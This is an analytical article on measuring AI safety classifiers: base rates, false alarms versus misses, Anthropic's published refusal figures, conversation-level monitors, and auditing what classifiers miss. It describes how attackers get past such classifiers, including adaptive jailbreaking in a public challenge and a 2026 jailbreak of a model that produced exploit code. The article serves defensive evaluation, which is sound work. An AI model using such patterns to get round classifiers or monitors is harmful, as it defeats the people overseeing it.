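A false alarm rate that looks negligible in a test, such as 0.05%, can interrupt tens of thousands of people a day on a large service. An operator can predict the number of interruptions fairly well. The amount of harm that gets through is much harder to predict, because harmful conversations are rare, attackers try again when they fail, and a missed conversation doesn't always lead to harm.

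### One day of traffic

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 50,000 | 99,949,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 50,950 | 99,949,050 | 100,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,950 flags are correct, a precision of just under 2%. If a person spent two minutes on each flag, the company would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days.

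The classifier makes 50,050 errors a day, of which 50,000 are false alarms and 50 are misses. Switching it off would leave 1,000 errors, all of them misses. But comparing these totals counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which few operators would accept. The classifier prevents 950 misses and causes 50,000 false alarms, so it is worth using if one miss is worse than about 53 false alarms.

That figure doesn't show whether the threshold is right. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this threshold is best only when a miss is as bad as about 1,700 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should keep the classifier but raise the threshold.

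The same caution about counting errors follows from the limit that Brümmer and colleagues proved on the share of wrong decisions. For a harm this rare, the limit equals the prior, so a perfectly calibrated classifier with its threshold set only to minimise errors would make at most 0.001 errors per hundred conversations, or 1,000 a day. The example classifier makes 50 times as many because its threshold is set to treat misses as much worse than false alarms.

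Brümmer and colleagues also give a version for weighted errors. With calibrated scores and the Bayes threshold, the average cost per trial can't exceed the smallest of:

- Cmiss × p, the cost of flagging nothing
- Cfa × (1 − p), the cost of flagging everything
- the equal risk, which is the value of Cmiss × Pmiss at the threshold where it equals Cfa × Pfa

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, flagging nothing is as bad as a million false alarms a day, and using the example classifier is as bad as 100,000. For a rare harm, the limit usually equals the loss from flagging nothing, so it guarantees little more than that a well-calibrated classifier is no worse than no classifier.

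### What happens when harm is rarer or more common

The next table keeps the same error rates and the same 100 million conversations, and changes only the share that are harmful.

| Share harmful | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision | False alarms a miss must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 49,950 | 66% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 49,995 | 16% | 5 |
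| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 50 | 50,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 1 million | 95 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.19% | 530 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.02% | 5,300 |

Once harm is rare, making it rarer hardly changes the number of false flags, so precision falls almost in proportion to the share of harmful conversations. For half the flags to be correct when 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.00095%, roughly 50 times lower. By the rule of thirty, measuring a rate that low would take over 3 million harmless conversations.

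The total number of flags is also a poor way to detect a new attack, because the more conversations the attack gets past the classifier, the less the total rises. Suppose a newly published jailbreak raises harmful conversations from 1,000 to 10,000 a day. If the classifier still catches 95% of them, flags rise by about 17%. If it catches only 20% of the 9,000 new ones, flags rise by less than 4%, while misses rise from 50 to 7,250 a day.

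### What the published production figures count

Anthropic's figure of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary of the research calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries. But Cunningham and colleagues define it in the paper as the proportion of queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. The two rates are related by:

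flag rate = (1 − p) × false alarm rate + p × detection rate

If 1 in 100,000 queries is harmful and the system catches 95% of them, a flag rate of 0.05% means a false alarm rate of 0.049%. If 1 in 5,000 is harmful, the same flag rate means a false alarm rate of 0.031%. The flag rate is a close upper limit on the false alarm rate when harm is rare, but it doesn't measure misses. A shadow deployment may also leave out what users do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question and triggering the classifier again.

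Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's 2025 system. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.38 percentage points as the increase in the refusal rate after adding classifiers, not the total rate. That was 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase that Anthropic's announcement said was not statistically significant.

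The evidence may be stronger than that verdict implies. The published error bars cover each system's refusal rate separately. If both systems answered the same conversations and the classifiers could only add refusals, 19 extra refusals would put the increase between about 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points.

The 0.38% figure also comes from a version that guarded only against chemical weapons. The prototype that withstood over 3,000 hours of red-teaming refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader rules, they measured what they call a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

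In its summary, Anthropic says the new system refuses 87% less than the original. That figure compares the original's increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, covering one kind of weapon, with the new system's flag rate on a month of traffic, covering four kinds. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system's flag rate is about a third lower than that. This comparison is fairer, though the two systems guarded different Claude models.

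Figures for Anthropic's newer models use other units. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated a further restriction, on some AI development work, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At launch, users got no notice when this restriction weakened the model's answers, so those affected by mistake had no clear way to know and complain.

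| Figure | Unit | Harms covered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | Claude.ai traffic | Weapons of mass destruction, prototype | Share refused |
| 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic | Same rules, improved method | Described as a false positive rate |
| 0.38% | Conversations | Chemical weapons | Increase in refusals |
| 0.073% | Queries | Four kinds of weapon, older design rebuilt | Flag rate |
| 0.05% | Queries | Four kinds of weapon, newer design | Flag rate |
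| Under 5% | Sessions | All of Fable 5's visible safeguards | Flag rate |
| 0.03% | Traffic | Some AI development work | Estimated share affected |

Anthropic has changed what it counts as a "false positive." *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, and calls these blocked requests false positives. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a harmless request inside the safety margin no longer counts. The user is still interrupted, so a company should report the margin's effect separately.

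None of these figures comes with a miss rate for live traffic. Anthropic also gave no such rate for the 85% cut in biology fallbacks it announced in August 2026, although it says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content.

### Messages, conversations and users

The number of people a classifier interrupts depends heavily on what its false alarm rate counts. Suppose 0.05% is the rate per message, a conversation has ten messages and a regular user has 30 conversations a month. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

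| Unit | Messages | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 10 | 0.5% |
| User over a month | 300 | 14% |

At the other extreme, the classifier might flag every message from a few users and none from anyone else, and all three rates would be 0.05%. On the service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.05% per message could therefore interrupt between 50,000 and about 500,000 of them. The operator can only find the actual number by counting the interrupted conversations.

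Counting sessions instead of queries may also explain part of the gap between 0.05% of queries for the Sonnet 4.5 system and up to 5% of sessions for Fable 5. If a session has ten queries and the flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of queries. The remaining factor of ten could come from Fable 5's wider safety margin and longer list of harms.

An operator can avoid this conversion by setting the threshold on whole conversations. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a separate model scores how safe the conversation looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. An alarm at any step of a safe conversation counts as a false alarm. To set the threshold, the operator takes the lowest score from each of a set of safe conversations and applies the conformal method from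 the phishing tests to those scores.

With 999 safe conversations and a target of 5%, at most 49 may raise an alarm. A target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 safe conversations, and with exactly that many, none may raise an alarm. The method keeps the false alarm rate within the target only on average, but Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps it within the target for all but a small, chosen share of possible calibration sets.

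In the study's tests on harmful content, false alarm rates stayed within the targets. But on conversations between red-teamers and an AI model, a monitor that used Llama Guard's scores caught fewer than 80% of unsafe conversations. A monitor whose scoring model was trained for another dataset's task caught nearly all of them. The calibration limits false alarms but can't improve the scores. In a related experiment, the false alarm targets ranged from 5% to 50%, so the study is weak evidence about performance at 0.05%.

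Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold does not account for how scores depend on the step. Longer conversations also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so an operator whose users move from short questions to long tasks with an AI agent would need to set the threshold again.

### Attackers who keep trying

Repetition helps attackers too. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting past it at least once in k attempts is:

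1 − 0.95^k

If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts and an over 99% chance in a hundred. But attempts by one person are rarely independent. If the classifier always gives the same decision on the same request, resending a blocked request won't get it through. Attackers may also differ in skill. The average miss rate would still be 5% if 5% of attackers had a method that worked 81% of the time and the rest had methods that worked 1% of the time.

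| Attempts per attacker | Independent attempts | Attackers with different methods | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% | 5% |

The red-teaming results for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers show that successes do cluster. Red-teamers submitted 113 reports, each describing an attempt to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in four. If every question had been answered in 30 reports, about as often as the easiest one, and successes were independent, fewer than one report would be expected to contain answers to more than six questions, but nine did. A method that works on one question is evidently much more likely to work on others.

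Attackers also learn as they go, which the table leaves out. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get past eight questions to win. Anthropic counted over 300,000 chats from the 339 participants who passed at least one. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four successes falling on those two days would be about 0.7%.

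Effort probably varied over the week, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day and participants had to pass the earlier questions first. Still, the timing is much more consistent with people building on what they had learned than with independent attempts. A miss rate from a fixed set of prompts can therefore overstate the success of a naive attacker who repeats a request and understate that of a persistent attacker who changes it.

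A service can also use failed attempts to identify attackers. With independent attempts and a 5% miss rate, an attacker fails 19 times on average before the first success. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers when it finds a weakness, which it did not do during the demonstration. Closer monitoring works less well against people who spread attempts over many accounts, and it will also flag some harmless users, such as chemists whose work keeps triggering the classifier.

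*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across many more queries than anyone could test. The highest probabilities matter because one query that nearly always produces the behaviour can cause more incidents than a million queries that almost never do. But the forecasts depend on the test queries resembling future ones. The paper suggests drawing test queries from past use or small trial releases, which may work for ordinary users but can't represent jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

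### How can an operator find what the classifier missed?

The most direct method is to review a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. In the main example, about one in 2 million of those is harmful. A sample of 100,000 would most likely contain no harmful conversations, and by the rule of three that would show only that the classifier misses at most about 3,000 a day, while the true number is 50. Reviewers would have to read 60 million conversations to expect to find 30 misses.

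If reviewers wrongly marked even 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, they would add about 100 false misses to a random sample of 100,000, so someone has to recheck every apparent miss. Random audits work better for common harms. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of that size would contain about five real misses.

The operator can improve the odds of finding misses by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewing a random tenth of those conversations would find about four misses, and each would count as ten, giving an estimate of 40. The estimate is rough, since finding four is consistent with anything from about 11 to 102 misses. The sample also excludes the other ten misses, which have low scores and may well be the best-disguised attacks, so the operator should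 keep sampling the rest of the traffic too.

Another approach is to work backwards from the flag rate. If the operator knows both error rates, rearranging the earlier formula gives the share of harmful conversations:

p = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the main example, the estimated share of harmful conversations is (0.0509495% − 0.05%) / (95% − 0.05%), or 0.001%, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so if the true false alarm rate were 0.0505% and the operator still used 0.05%, the estimate would be about 50% too high. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 1% of its value would take about 54 million labelled harmless conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the same mistake would change the estimate by only about 0.5%, so the correction is much more useful for common harms.

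Reviewing flagged conversations avoids the subtraction. From a random 1,000 flags, reviewers would confirm about 19, which implies about 950 correct flags a day. The operator can then estimate the misses from the detection rate:

misses = correct flags × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

| Detection rate | Misses implied by 950 correct flags |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50 |
| 80% | 240 |
| 50% | 950 |
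| 20% | 3,800 |

Correct flags are fairly easy to count, but the detection rate usually comes from test prompts and red-teaming. If real attackers disguise their requests in ways the tests left out, the true detection rate could be much lower than estimated, even with the same number of correct flags.

A second detector can help check the classifier's detection rate. Suppose a slower monitor examines conversations afterwards and finds 400 harmful ones, 380 of which the classifier had also flagged. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the classifier's detection rate is 95%. If the same disguises get past both, the true rate is lower. User reports, police inquiries and interviews with banned users can reveal harmful conversations that both detectors missed, though these aren't random samples either.

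### Learning from partly labelled alarms

Companies can rarely afford to label every alarm, but they can easily collect some conversations they know are safe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use such examples to decide which alarms people should review first. They studied monitors that check the record of an AI agent's actions, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. Those benchmarks contain far more unsafe behaviour than ordinary traffic, so the share of alarms that are false could be much higher in live use, as it is in the main example.

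Yan and colleagues start with 40 records known to be safe and a set of unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted the known safe records, whereas the false alarms are safe records it rejected. A model trained only to tell the two sets apart would therefore repeat the monitor's mistakes. To avoid this, they adjust the safe examples to look more like alarms and don't treat every alarm as unsafe during training. They then combine the rankings from several models into one.

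Of the 510 alarms, 239 were false. The study compared how many false alarms a reviewer would find in the first 27 alarms and in the first 104.

| Order of review | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own scores | 12 | 50 |
| Best earlier method of this kind | 17 | 53 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 23 | 65 |

On a larger set of 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, the new method found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, while the earlier method found 66. This is good evidence that a few known safe examples can make reviews more efficient. A company could use the confirmed false alarms to restore service to users or improve its classifier.

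But a ranked review gives a biased estimate of precision. About 84% of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 47% of all 510. To estimate precision, an operator still needs a random sample of alarms. Ranked review also covers only conversations that the monitor flagged, so an operator can't use it to estimate misses.

### From a missed conversation to harm

A missed conversation is an opportunity for harm, and several other things have to happen before anyone gets hurt. The model has to answer, and the answer has to be correct and detailed enough to use. The user has to act on it, and must gain something that a search engine or a weaker model wouldn't have provided. A rough formula for the expected number of extra attacks is:

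extra attacks = misses × share answered usefully × share of users who act × increase in the chance of success

Suppose half of the 50 daily misses produce a useful answer, 1 in 100 of the users who get one acts on it, and the answer raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds 0.005 successful attacks a day, or nearly two a year. If only 1 in 10,000 acts on it, the misses add about one successful attack every 55 years, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. The formula also treats each miss as a separate person, but 50 missed conversations could come from one persistent attacker.

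| What must be known | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| How many different people are behind the misses | Account records and investigations |
| How often the model gives a useful answer | Experts grading the answers to missed requests |
| How much the answer adds to other sources | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
| How many users intend harm and act on it | Threat intelligence and crime records |
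| How much damage a successful attack does | Studies of past attacks |

A conversation that the classifier catches can still cause harm if the classifier stops it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the answer revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped it. Counting those cases as misses adds about 1.2 percentage points to the miss rate.

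Sharma and colleagues also give a simple model of how jailbreaks could lead to attacks, in which a person must complete all 50 steps of a process. With an unguarded AI model, the person has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the person has a 60% chance of getting help as good as the unguarded model's on each step, and otherwise gets partial help, which gives a 50% chance of completing it. They based the 60% on their most successful red-teamer.

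With the classifiers, the average chance of completing one step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 7.7% without classifiers to about 2 in a million with them, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, and stress that the model is only an illustration.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that a jailbreak that works on one step works on all of them, so that 60% of attackers get full help and 40% get only partial help. The average chance of success is then 4.6%, only 1.7 times lower than without the classifiers. The truth is probably in between, since the red-teamers' successes clustered but no report answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also note that real users could recover from some wrong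 answers by asking again. The model is therefore a good reason to test for jailbreaks that work on many questions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many attacks the classifiers prevent.

An event in June 2026 shows that the consequences of a miss can be out of proportion to the harm it enables. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users for over two weeks, until 1 July. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, which suggests the miss gave an attacker almost nothing new.

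Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These criteria would help a company decide which misses to fix first, but to estimate the number of attacks, it would still need to know how many people are attempting them.
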